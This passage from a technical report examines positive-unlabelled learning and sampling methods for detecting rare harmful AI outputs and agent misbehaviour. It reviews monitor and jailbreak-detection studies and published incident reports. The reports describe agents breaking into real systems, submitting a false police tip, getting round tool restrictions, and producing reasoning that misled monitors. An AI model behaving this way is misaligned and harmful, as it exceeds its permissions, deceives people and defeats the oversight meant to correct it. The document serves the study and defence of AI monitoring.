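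Most methods therefore estimate the largest π that fits and assume it is the true one. This assumption holds if the benign distribution is not a mixture that includes the harmful distribution, a condition called irreducibility. In practice, this requires some recognisable kind of output that is almost always harmful. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) instead assumes that certain features are unrelated within each class.

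Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, looks for that almost-always-harmful kind at the top of the ranking. At each cutoff it divides the share of the log above the cutoff by the share of held-out positives above it, and takes the smallest ratio as the estimate. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses the method, writes out why this works:

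q / TPR = π + (1 − π) · FPR / TPR.

If no benign outputs score above the cutoff, the last term disappears and the ratio equals π. Otherwise, the ratio overestimates π by a factor of 1/precision. In the worked case, the ratio is 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002, twice the true π, because half of the top 1,000 outputs are benign.

The smallest ratio is unreliable when there are few held-out cases. If one of the 50 scores higher than every output in the log, the ratio at that point is zero, and so is the estimate. Garg and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cutoff with the lowest upper confidence limit instead of the lowest ratio. But for a log of 10 million outputs, their limit on the error is at least 0.0005, even if every held-out case scores above the cutoff. In the log with 100 harmful outputs, π is 0.00001, one-fiftieth of that limit. The limit is loose, so the actual error may be smaller, but the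 limit doesn't show that the estimate is accurate when harm is this rare.

Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, start with a prior that is too high, train a classifier with it, take the classifier's average output on the unlabelled data as the new prior, and repeat. With unlimited data, this converges to the largest prior consistent with the data. In practice, starting at 0.9 when the true prior was 0.2 could push the classifier's output towards 1, so they restart from a lower value when that happens. Their comparison with older methods used 400 labelled positives and priors between 0.2 and 0.8, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works at a prior of 0.001.

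### Reading the top of the list and a random slice

The review team can supply most of the information missing from the data. If it reads the 1,000 top-ranked outputs and finds 500 harmful ones, precision is 50%, with a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about π. The false positive rate is 0.01%, because the 500 benign outputs the team found are that share of all benign outputs. The provider knows the total number of benign outputs almost exactly because nearly the whole log is benign.

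Combining this precision with the recall of the held-out cases also gives an estimate of the prior:

π = precision · (k / n_U) / recall = 0.5 × 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.001.

Unlike Best Bin Estimation, this method does not need a pure top bin. Its weak point is the recall estimate, whose confidence interval alone allows π to be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.003. If the held-out cases over-represent easily noticed harm, the recall estimate is probably too high, which would make the estimate of π too low.

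A random sample of the log does not depend on how anyone found the held-out cases, but counting rare events this way takes many readings. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the team spent 100 of its 1,000 daily readings on random outputs, it would find about 25 harmful ones in 250 working days, enough to estimate π with a standard error of about 20% of its value. The team could also measure recall on these 25 cases, as long as its readers don't consistently miss some kinds of harm.

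The team can get more from its reading by sampling the upper part of the list more heavily. Suppose the team reads 1,000 outputs from each part of the ranking, and the provider's 5,000 harmful outputs are spread over the parts as follows.

| Part of the list | Outputs | Harmful | Expected finds | Outputs that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 50,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 41 | 49 |
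| The rest | 4,950,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 4,950 |

Weighting each harmful output that reviewers find by the number of outputs it represents, then adding up the weights, gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of harmful outputs. In the middle part, one day's reading gives an estimate of 2,000, with a standard error of about 300. The ranker's score makes this possible by concentrating harmful outputs where a small sample will include some of them.

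The 1,000 outputs from the rest of the list will probably contain no harmful ones, and the estimated π would then be 0.0005. Finding one would raise the estimate to 0.0015. Even if the team finds none that day, up to about 15,000 harmful outputs could remain in the rest of the list at 95% confidence, so the team needs to read random outputs for many more days before it can say how much harm the ranker misses.

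## Experiments on prompts, model outputs and agent logs

Most recent experiments on AI prompts, outputs and agent logs report a gain from unlabelled data, but each differs from the provider's problem in some way. The closest one applies PU learning with confirmed safe behaviour as the labelled data, instead of confirmed harm. Others start with labels for both classes, or with no confirmed cases. In the one study where harm was about as rare as in the provider's log, adding more benign data made the detector worse.

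### Ranking alarms with safe behaviour as the positive class

A trajectory is the record of the steps an AI agent takes during a task, such as running code or reading web pages. A safety monitor raises an alarm when a trajectory looks dangerous. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* examines alarms in four pairings of a monitor with a benchmark, where between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. It aims to rank the false alarms at the top of a list so that reviewers can clear them first.

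The researchers therefore reversed the usual classes, treating safe trajectories as the positives and the alarms as the unlabelled mixture. For each pairing, they trained on 40 trajectories verified as safe and 249 to 949 unlabelled alarms. They then ranked 510 other alarms, of which 239 were false.

All 40 labelled safe trajectories had passed the monitor without an alarm. False alarms are safe trajectories that the monitor flagged, so none of them could be labelled, and the labelling propensity is zero for exactly the cases that the ranker has to find. A ranker that only reproduced the monitor's flags would score every labelled safe example above every alarm, for a PU AUC of 1, but would put false and genuine alarms in random order.

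The method tries to get around this in two stages. The first trains a ranker:

1. Train a classifier to tell the 40 safe examples from the alarms. It learns what makes the monitor raise an alarm, which is different from what makes a trajectory unsafe.
2. Shift each safe example's internal representation to the boundary of this classifier, where it resembles something the monitor might have flagged. If the shift is large, rely more on the original.
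3. Train a PU ranker to score the shifted examples above the alarms, but push down less hard on alarms that look as if they might be false.
4. Repeat this from three random starting points. Then train a final ranker that also learns from the median of the three orders.

The second stage adjusts the ranker's list without changing the ranker. It sorts trajectories into groups and subgroups and moves an alarm up if safe examples support its group. If a subgroup has too few safe examples nearby, the larger group counts for more. The adjustment is bigger for alarms on which the three earlier rankers probably agree.

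The table compares the result with simpler rankings. Average precision is the average, across all false alarms in the list, of the share of alarms up to and including that one that were false. PULDA, a PU classifier that builds on Dist-PU, was the strongest of eight PU baselines. The one-class method draws a boundary around the 40 safe examples and ignores the unlabelled alarms. The figures for random order follow from the number of false alarms in each pairing.

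| Ranking | Average precision | AUC | False alarms in top 5% (27 alarms) | False alarms in top 20% (104 alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.49 | 0.50 | 12.6 | 48.9 |
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 0.552 | 12 | 50 |
| One-class method | 0.577 | 0.593 | 14 | 52 |
| Language-model judge | 0.578 | 0.572 | 18 | 50 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 0.594 | 17 | 53.3 |
| Two-stage method | 0.644 | 0.617 | 22.7 | 65 |

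The two-stage method's average precision was 0.6444, 5.27 to 16.98 percentage points above the eight PU baselines. At a 5% review budget, it found 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA. That is fewer than six extra among the 27 alarms reviewers would read, so a different set of alarms might have given a noticeably different figure.

A larger test, on 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, gives better evidence. Only 16% of these alarms were false. The top 5% of the method's ranking, about 200 alarms, contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for PULDA and 34 for the monitor's own score. Average precision was 0.287, compared with 0.244 for PULDA, and the 95% interval for the gain was 3.1 to 5.6 points.

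### Whether the unlabelled alarms helped

Of the eight standard PU methods, only PULDA had a higher average precision than the one-class method, which only measures similarity to the labelled examples. PULDA led by 0.015 on average precision and by 0.001 on AUC. Dist-PU tied with the one-class method on average precision, and the other six scored lower. In theory, a PU ranker should easily beat the one-class method. Most probably failed to do so because of the monitor's selection, since comparing safe examples with alarms mostly trains a ranker to recognise alarms.

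The iterative method of Bekker and colleagues, which estimates labelling propensities, did not solve the problem either. Its AUC was 0.545, compared with 0.552 for the monitor's own score. This fits the theory, since no weighting can make up for a kind of example that is never labelled.

The two-stage method clearly beat the one-class method, by 0.067 in average precision. A basic version of its ranker scored 0.584. Shifting the safe examples and protecting likely false alarms raised this to 0.604, learning from the three rankers raised it to 0.619, and adjusting the list added the last 0.025.

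More labels also raised the average precision, which was 0.593 with 10 safe examples per pairing instead of 40, and 0.665 with 80. The method was less sensitive to its estimate of how many alarms to protect. This estimate was between 1% and 2.4%, far below the true share of false alarms, but multiplying it by eight lowered the average precision only to 0.615.

Part of the gain comes from training on the unlabelled alarms that the method has to rank, and from comparing them with each other in the second stage. Each new batch of alarms therefore needs some refitting. This takes under three minutes on one high-end GPU once the monitor's representations are available, which would be no obstacle for a provider that ranks its log once a day.

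A provider looking for harm could read the list from the bottom, which would rank genuine alarms with the same AUC of 0.617. But the AUC is a poor guide to the first few alarms on the reversed list, and the researchers only counted what was at the top of the original list.

### Re-judging the alarms with a language model

The language-model judge in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its input for each alarm was the safety policy, the task and the trajectory, with no safe examples or monitor score. It found 18 false alarms at the 5% budget, one more than PULDA and about five fewer than the two-stage method. At the 20% budget it found 50, hardly more than random order would.

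The researchers conclude that PU learning adds information that judging each alarm separately does not provide. This is true of the judge they tested, but a stronger judge might do much better. Fang, Chen and colleagues asked several models how likely a prompt was to produce a harmful answer in *VLMGuard* (2024, revised 2026), and the size of the judge clearly mattered. The average AUC was 0.725 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.853 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.894 for GPT-5.4. However, these were prompts with images, not agent trajectories.

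The judge's prompt in the alarm study also did not include the 40 safe examples, which would fit into the prompt of many current models if the trajectories were short enough. The comparison therefore does not show whether a provider should use its few labels to train a ranker or to instruct a judge.

### A few labels of both classes

Other studies use unlabelled text to improve a classifier that already has labelled examples of both harmful and benign text. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) took 200 or 2,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful, from the WildGuardMix dataset. They used the rest of the training data, about 77,000 prompts or 34,000 prompt-response pairs, without labels.

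The classifier predicts a label for each unlabelled text and, if its confidence is high enough, learns to give the same label to a reworded version. Two language models reworded the texts by replacing suspicious phrases with others that kept the same intent.

The table shows F1 scores for MultiMatch, the most elaborate of the three training algorithms tested. F1 combines precision and recall on the harmful class into one number. The classifier was trained only on WildGuardMix, so the other datasets test whether it generalises.

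| Test data | 200 labels only | 200 labels and unlabelled | 2,000 labels only | 2,000 labels and unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, WildGuard | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Prompts, OAIMod | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Responses, WildGuard | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.672 |
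| Responses, Aegis 2.0 | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.683 |

Unlabelled data helped in ten of the twelve comparisons. On WildGuard prompts, a classifier trained on 2,000 labels plus unlabelled data came within 0.014 of one trained on all 77,000 labels. But on OAIMod, a set of prompts from OpenAI, all six semi-supervised versions did worse than the classifier trained on 2,000 labels alone. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their unlabelled data, which came from a single dataset, was not varied enough.

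The gain also depended on the rewording method. When translating each text into another language and back replaced rewording by language models, F1 on Aegis prompts with 200 labels fell to between 0.546 and 0.571, below the 0.642 from labels alone. The labelled-only classifier had no reworded texts to train on, so some of its deficit against the language-model version may come from this rather than from the lack of unlabelled data.

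*U-GIFT* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to detect toxic posts on social media. Its classifier makes several predictions for each unlabelled post, each time with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions agree, it adds the post to its training data with the predicted label. In the setting with the fewest labels (5-shot), this improved performance by 14.92% over the same language model trained on the labels alone. The posts were written by people, and the starting labels again covered both classes.

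These are few labels by the field's standards. The detector in Qiu and Li's (2026) *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* needs 66% to 75% fewer labels than their baseline classifier, but that is still between 1,488 and 15,846 per dataset. In their sample of WildGuardMix, 53% of the test prompts were harmful. Dinută and colleagues' unlabelled data also came from WildGuardMix and probably had a similar share. Confident guesses about harm are much more likely to be right in such data than in a log where one output in a thousand is harmful.

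### Retraining a detector on its own verdicts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

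They then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using its own verdicts as labels for everything after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same share as when retraining with the true labels.

This is self-training rather than PU learning, because it starts with labels for both classes and treats every later verdict as correct. It also needs a good starting point. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

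| Detector | One week of starting labels | One month of starting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With one week of labels, self-training achieved less than half the improvement that true labels would have given. At a false positive rate of 1%, it did slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% against 98.0%). The main source of jailbreaks supplied ten a day, or about 70 in the first week and 300 in the first month. The provider's 50 confirmed cases are closer to the one-week total, and the provider has no benign labels.

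Piet and colleagues' dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be on real traffic. They sampled 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes. Each template appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request each time, so a detector that recognises a template in one prompt can be trained on that prompt to recognise it in others. The researchers also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it.

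The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a publicly available chatbot. To remove hidden jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues ran the prompts through the model Mistral and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag toxic answers. They read the 1,200 prompts that produced these answers and found 54 jailbreaks. Nobody read the remaining prompts, so a jailbreak that failed against Mistral would still count as benign.

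New kinds of attack were much harder to detect. Two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, produce jailbreaks that look different from those people write. Of the jailbreaks that led to harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. If such prompts had been part of the weekly data, the detector would have labelled most of them benign and then trained on those wrong labels.

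Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system that tests what a prompt does. When an answer is harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the suspected jailbreak and checks whether the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The system needs no training labels, and it caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had led to harmful answers.

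Its false positive rate was 1%, so it would flag about 50,000 benign items in the provider's log. That is too many to read if it is used as a filter, but reviewing a small sample of the flagged items could yield confirmed cases that an existing ranker would miss.

### Starting with no confirmed cases

Fang and colleagues tried to find malicious prompts in an unlabelled log of combined text and image prompts, without any confirmed malicious examples. Their method takes a vision-language model's internal representation of each prompt, subtracts the average, and finds the directions in which the representations vary most. A prompt that lies far out along these directions gets a high score. The method treats the highest-scoring prompts as malicious and the rest as benign, then trains a classifier on these guessed labels.

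In the main tests, 0.5% of the unlabelled prompts were malicious. The average AUC over three combinations of datasets was 0.948 with the best small model, compared with 0.894 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. With another model, LLaVA, it was 0.930, about the same as the 0.928 of a detector trained on full labels.

But Fang and colleagues did use 100 labelled prompts from the same benchmarks to choose the model layer, the number of directions and the cutoff for the first guesses. In two of the three tests, the unlabelled log contained only four or six malicious prompts, so the 100 labels may well have held more information about malicious prompts than the log did. With only one malicious prompt left in the log, the AUC was still 0.882. A fairer test of the log would compare the method with a classifier trained directly on the same 100 labels.

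The first guesses also contained many mistakes. In one test, six of 1,281 prompts were malicious, and the method picked out 20 prompts, including five of the six. The classifier was still more accurate than the scores used to create its training labels.

More benign prompts in the log made the results worse. With the number of malicious prompts fixed, the AUC fell from 0.978 with 100 benign prompts to 0.962 with 400 and 0.920 with 1,275. Fang and colleagues suggest periodically removing benign prompts from the log.

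Their analysis of the variance helps to explain this. If Δ is the distance between the average malicious and the average benign representation, the difference between the classes contributes

π(1 − π)Δ²

to the variance. The method can find this direction only if the contribution stands out from ordinary differences in topic, length and style. If these have a standard deviation of σ, Δ has to be roughly σ/√(π(1 − π)) or more. This is about 3σ when one prompt in ten is malicious and 32σ when one in a thousand is. A PU ranker does not have this problem, because its confirmed cases already show where to look.

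The results at low false positive rates are less impressive than the AUC. On one combination of datasets with an AUC of 0.944, the detector caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1% and 33% at a rate of 0.1%. If it did as well on the provider's log at the 0.1% rate, it would flag about 1,660 harmful outputs and 5,000 benign ones. But the test set had only 558 benign prompts, and 0.1% of that is about half a prompt, so the 33% figure depends on the score of the highest-scoring benign prompt.

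Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the detector. When an attacker with full access to the detector made small changes to the images, the AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.824. Moving the malicious text into the image gave an AUC of 0.957, so it did not help the attacker.

The idea comes from earlier work on false statements. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applied it to unlabelled answers from language models, some truthful and some made up. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite false answers, its AUC with one model was 0.786, compared with 0.680 for the best competing method and 0.810 for a detector trained with labels. On three other datasets it beat the best competitor by 0.014, 0.017 and 0.137. Du and colleagues again used 100 labelled examples to choose the settings, and on TruthfulQA they had only about 500 unlabelled ones for training. They also judged whether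 an answer was truthful by its similarity to a reference answer, which is easier to automate than judging harm.

### What the experiments leave untested

The table shows what each of the main studies compared. For the alarm study, the positives are false alarms.

| Study | Labels | Positives in the unlabelled data | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* | 40 safe examples per pairing | 39–58% of the alarms ranked | 0.067 in average precision | One-class method |
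| Dinută and colleagues | 100 harmful, 100 benign | About half | 0.047 in F1 on WildGuard prompts | Classifier trained on the same labels |
| Piet and colleagues | All prompts from the first month | 17% of the whole dataset | 3.9 points fewer missed jailbreaks | Detector without retraining |
| Fang and colleagues | 100 prompts for choosing settings | 0.5% | 0.054 in AUC | GPT-5.4 as judge |

The gains are not comparable because the measures and baselines differ. The first three rows compare methods that had the same labels, but positives were common, making up at least 17% of the data in each. Only the last row involves rare harm, and the judge in that comparison had no labelled examples.

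None of these studies trained a ranker on a few confirmed harmful outputs and a log in which harm was rare. The alarm study comes closest to this setup in its labels, and the study by Fang and colleagues comes closest in how rare harm was. None of them tested the plain PU rankers that need no class prior. The eight PU baselines in the alarm study are all classifiers, and several rely on an estimate of the prior, so their poor results are only weak evidence of how a ranker trained with a symmetric loss would perform.

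The tests are also too small to show how the methods perform at the very top of a long list. The smallest review budget in the alarm study was 1% of the 4,054 alarms, or about 41. Within that budget, the two-stage method found 32 false alarms and PULDA found 23. The provider's budget of 0.02% would cover less than one alarm in this study.

WildChat could support a more realistic experiment. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%, then moved them to the other class. Someone could train a PU ranker on half of these jailbreaks and count how many of the other half it places in the top 100. But all 54 had produced answers that a moderation tool flagged, so a high score might only show that the ranker had learned what the tool detects. People would have to read a random sample of the prompts the tool did not flag to find out whether the ranker also catches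 other jailbreaks.

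## What deployed systems report about their traffic and confirmed cases

Reports that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026 support the assumption that harm is rare, at least for the kinds of harm their monitors detect. The reports contradict several other assumptions behind PU ranking. Companies confirm some harms more readily than others, they sometimes confirm cases months late, and many confirmed cases come from the same few actors.

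### How rare harm is

Some published rates measure how often AI agents misbehave. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, from automated monitors that scan completions after the model produces them. A completion is a single output, and an agent can produce many during one task.

Other rates come from hacking exercises, in which a model must retrieve data from a simulated network. After a configuration mistake connected such exercises to the internet, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in some runs, which Anthropic counted in a September 2026 assessment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a similar exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

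| Behaviour | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction | – | completions | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Expanding a subagent's permissions | – | completions | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | – | completions | under 1 in 500,000 |
| Unauthorised data transfer | – | completions | under 1 in 500,000 |
| Break-ins, Anthropic's first scan | 6 runs | about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 23,500 |
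| Break-ins, Anthropic's wider scan | 7 runs | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's test | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The two break-in rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, although the second scan found only one more run with a break-in. The first scan covered exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. The second also covered other tests, training environments and subagent logs, where a break-in was much less likely. UK AISI's rate is far higher, at least partly because every run was a hacking task with internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models.

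The provider assumes a class prior of one in a thousand, which is at least ten times the rate of any of the first four behaviours. At those behaviours' rates, its log of 5 million outputs would contain fewer than 500 cases of getting round a restriction and fewer than 10 of clear dishonesty. However, rates per completion can make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. If a task takes 100 completions and each violation happens in a different task, a violation in 1 of every 10,000 completions means a violation in 1 of every 100 tasks.

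The rates also leave out whatever the monitors missed. Anthropic's wider scan picked out the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review them. It found the four known incidents again, and no others as severe. This is weak evidence that the scan catches most incidents, because a scan with an independent 47% chance of catching each one would still catch all four about one time in twenty. It is even weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, since all four incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner.

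Misuse by customers is harder to count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so counting them would not give a rate. The 0.27% jailbreak rate in the WildChat prompts is closer to the provider's prior, but it dates from 2023 and leaves out any jailbreaks the moderation tool missed.

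### How cases get confirmed

Automated monitors can examine every output sent to them, but some outputs are never sent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The classifiers therefore could not have confirmed any cases in those chats during that period, whatever they contained.

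A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. In the break-in that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its reasoning said throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

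Tips and investigations find harm that leaves traces outside the AI provider's own logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, investigators linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to activity that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. An email address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In a second *Cyber Operation* case study, investigators matched accounts to a report by the security company Trellix, and in a third, they matched accounts to posts in a criminal Telegram channel. Tips and investigations are likely to miss someone who has obtained dangerous instructions but not yet acted on them.

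A user who wants a harmful output has no reason to report it, and its victims may never notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of agent misbehaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
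- using URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web tool.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, because the site had marked it as spam. A monitor that only checked actions against instructions might also have missed it. Anthropic had forbidden logins, purchases and entering personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its instructions "did not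 rule out form submissions".

Deliberate testing can confirm harms that are very rare in ordinary use. UK AISI found a larger number of harmful runs in 43 test runs than Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts. But if the provider used such runs as confirmed cases, its ranker might learn to recognise hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own four incidents is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

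Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) led Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

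### How late confirmed cases arrive

The time from a harmful act to its confirmation ranges from minutes to months. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the run three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped it 2.5 hours after that.

The false tip took much longer. Claude submitted it on 18 July 2026 and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable". The 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it, so they are an upper limit on the detection delay.

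One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first scan used an automated search to collect the relevant transcripts, and the search missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found them while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

These delays are another form of uneven labelling, because a new kind of harm has had less time to be found than an old one. Suppose that confirmation takes 81 days on average and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. Of the cases that staff will eventually confirm, the share they have confirmed after t days is

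1 − e^(−t/81).

This share is 31% after 30 days and 99% after a year. A kind of harm that appeared a month ago would have less than a third of the training weight it should have. The provider could correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of the share for its age. The provider knows the dates, so this part of the labelling propensity is easier to estimate than most. But a new kind of harm with no confirmed cases would still have no weight, and cases that nobody ever finds have no recorded delay.

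### Why 50 cases from two actors are worth less

Companies often confirm harm by investigating actors rather than individual outputs. An investigator who follows a tip to a group of accounts can confirm dozens of outputs in a day, and those outputs may all be similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. The network combined prompts written by people with an automated chatbot, which could easily have produced hundreds of near-identical messages.

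The effect on the measured PU AUC can be calculated. Let σ be, as before, the standard deviation of the shares of the log that the confirmed cases outrank, and ρ the correlation between the shares of two cases from the same actor. If n cases come from unrelated actors with m cases each, the measured PU AUC has variance

(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

because each case varies together with m − 1 others. The cases are therefore worth as much as

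n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 50 cases from two actors with 25 each, using the earlier standard deviation of 0.15.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent cases | Standard error of the PU AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.106 |

A few cases from new actors would help more than additional outputs from the same two, which would hardly help. With ρ at 0.5, another 50 outputs from those two would raise the equivalent number from 3.8 to 3.9, and it can never exceed 4, the number of actors divided by ρ.

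The correlation depends on how varied an actor's outputs are. It is probably high for an automated chatbot and lower for the operation that WhatsApp reported, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The provider could estimate ρ from its own cases, but not well if those cases come from only two actors.

Of the seven runs in Anthropic's break-ins, four were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same target. If repeats add no information, the seven runs count as only 7²/(4² + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 2.6, independent runs. Giving each of the four incidents the same total weight raises this to 4. The provider could similarly give each actor the same weight, although this also reduces the influence of actors who cause more of the harm.

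Related cases can also make a ranker look better than it is. If outputs from one scam appear in both the training and held-out cases, a ranker that has learned the scam's wording will do well on the held-out ones too. The provider should put all of an actor's cases on the same side of the split, so with two actors it would train on one actor's cases and test on the other's.

This requires knowing which cases belong together, and account names are not enough to establish that. Anthropic's threat report describes several groups of hackers, with their own tools and methods, that turned out to belong to one extortion operation. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, and the activity presumably appeared under the victim's name. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that the company had disrupted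 before.

### How fast traffic changes

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this approach spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group was evading security products on its victims' computers, not Anthropic's monitors, but it could presumably use a similar loop against any monitor whose verdicts it could see.

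New models also change the traffic. When Anthropic recreated part of the PyPI incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the threat report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Confirmed cases from that report would therefore come almost entirely from Anthropic's other models, which may write differently.

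The response to an incident can change traffic suddenly. By the time it disclosed the false tip, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. UK AISI has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. A ranker trained on the old cases and a new evaluation log could learn to detect live websites instead of harm.

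### What is missing from the log

Some traffic never enters a log. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation lists the basic version as eligible for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep the customer's data. A newer version, which runs code to filter web pages, is not eligible by default. A log could therefore over-represent the newer version for reasons unrelated to harm. This would not affect the ranking of retained outputs, but it would matter if the provider also used the ranker to score unretained traffic as it arrived.

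A log may also contain only part of an operation. OpenAI found that the returning influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators apparently run by other companies. The videos would not be in OpenAI's log, and the prompts might look harmless on their own. OpenAI also reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

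Companies do not always monitor their own agents either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic's August report covers an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Rein warns that agents may learn to tamper with records of their own actions, though he thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour.

Blocking creates a different gap in the data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The attempts it detects therefore quickly become confirmed cases, while completed escapes remain in the log only if the classifier missed them. A ranker trained on the blocked attempts would mostly learn to find what the classifier already catches.

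### Checking the assumptions

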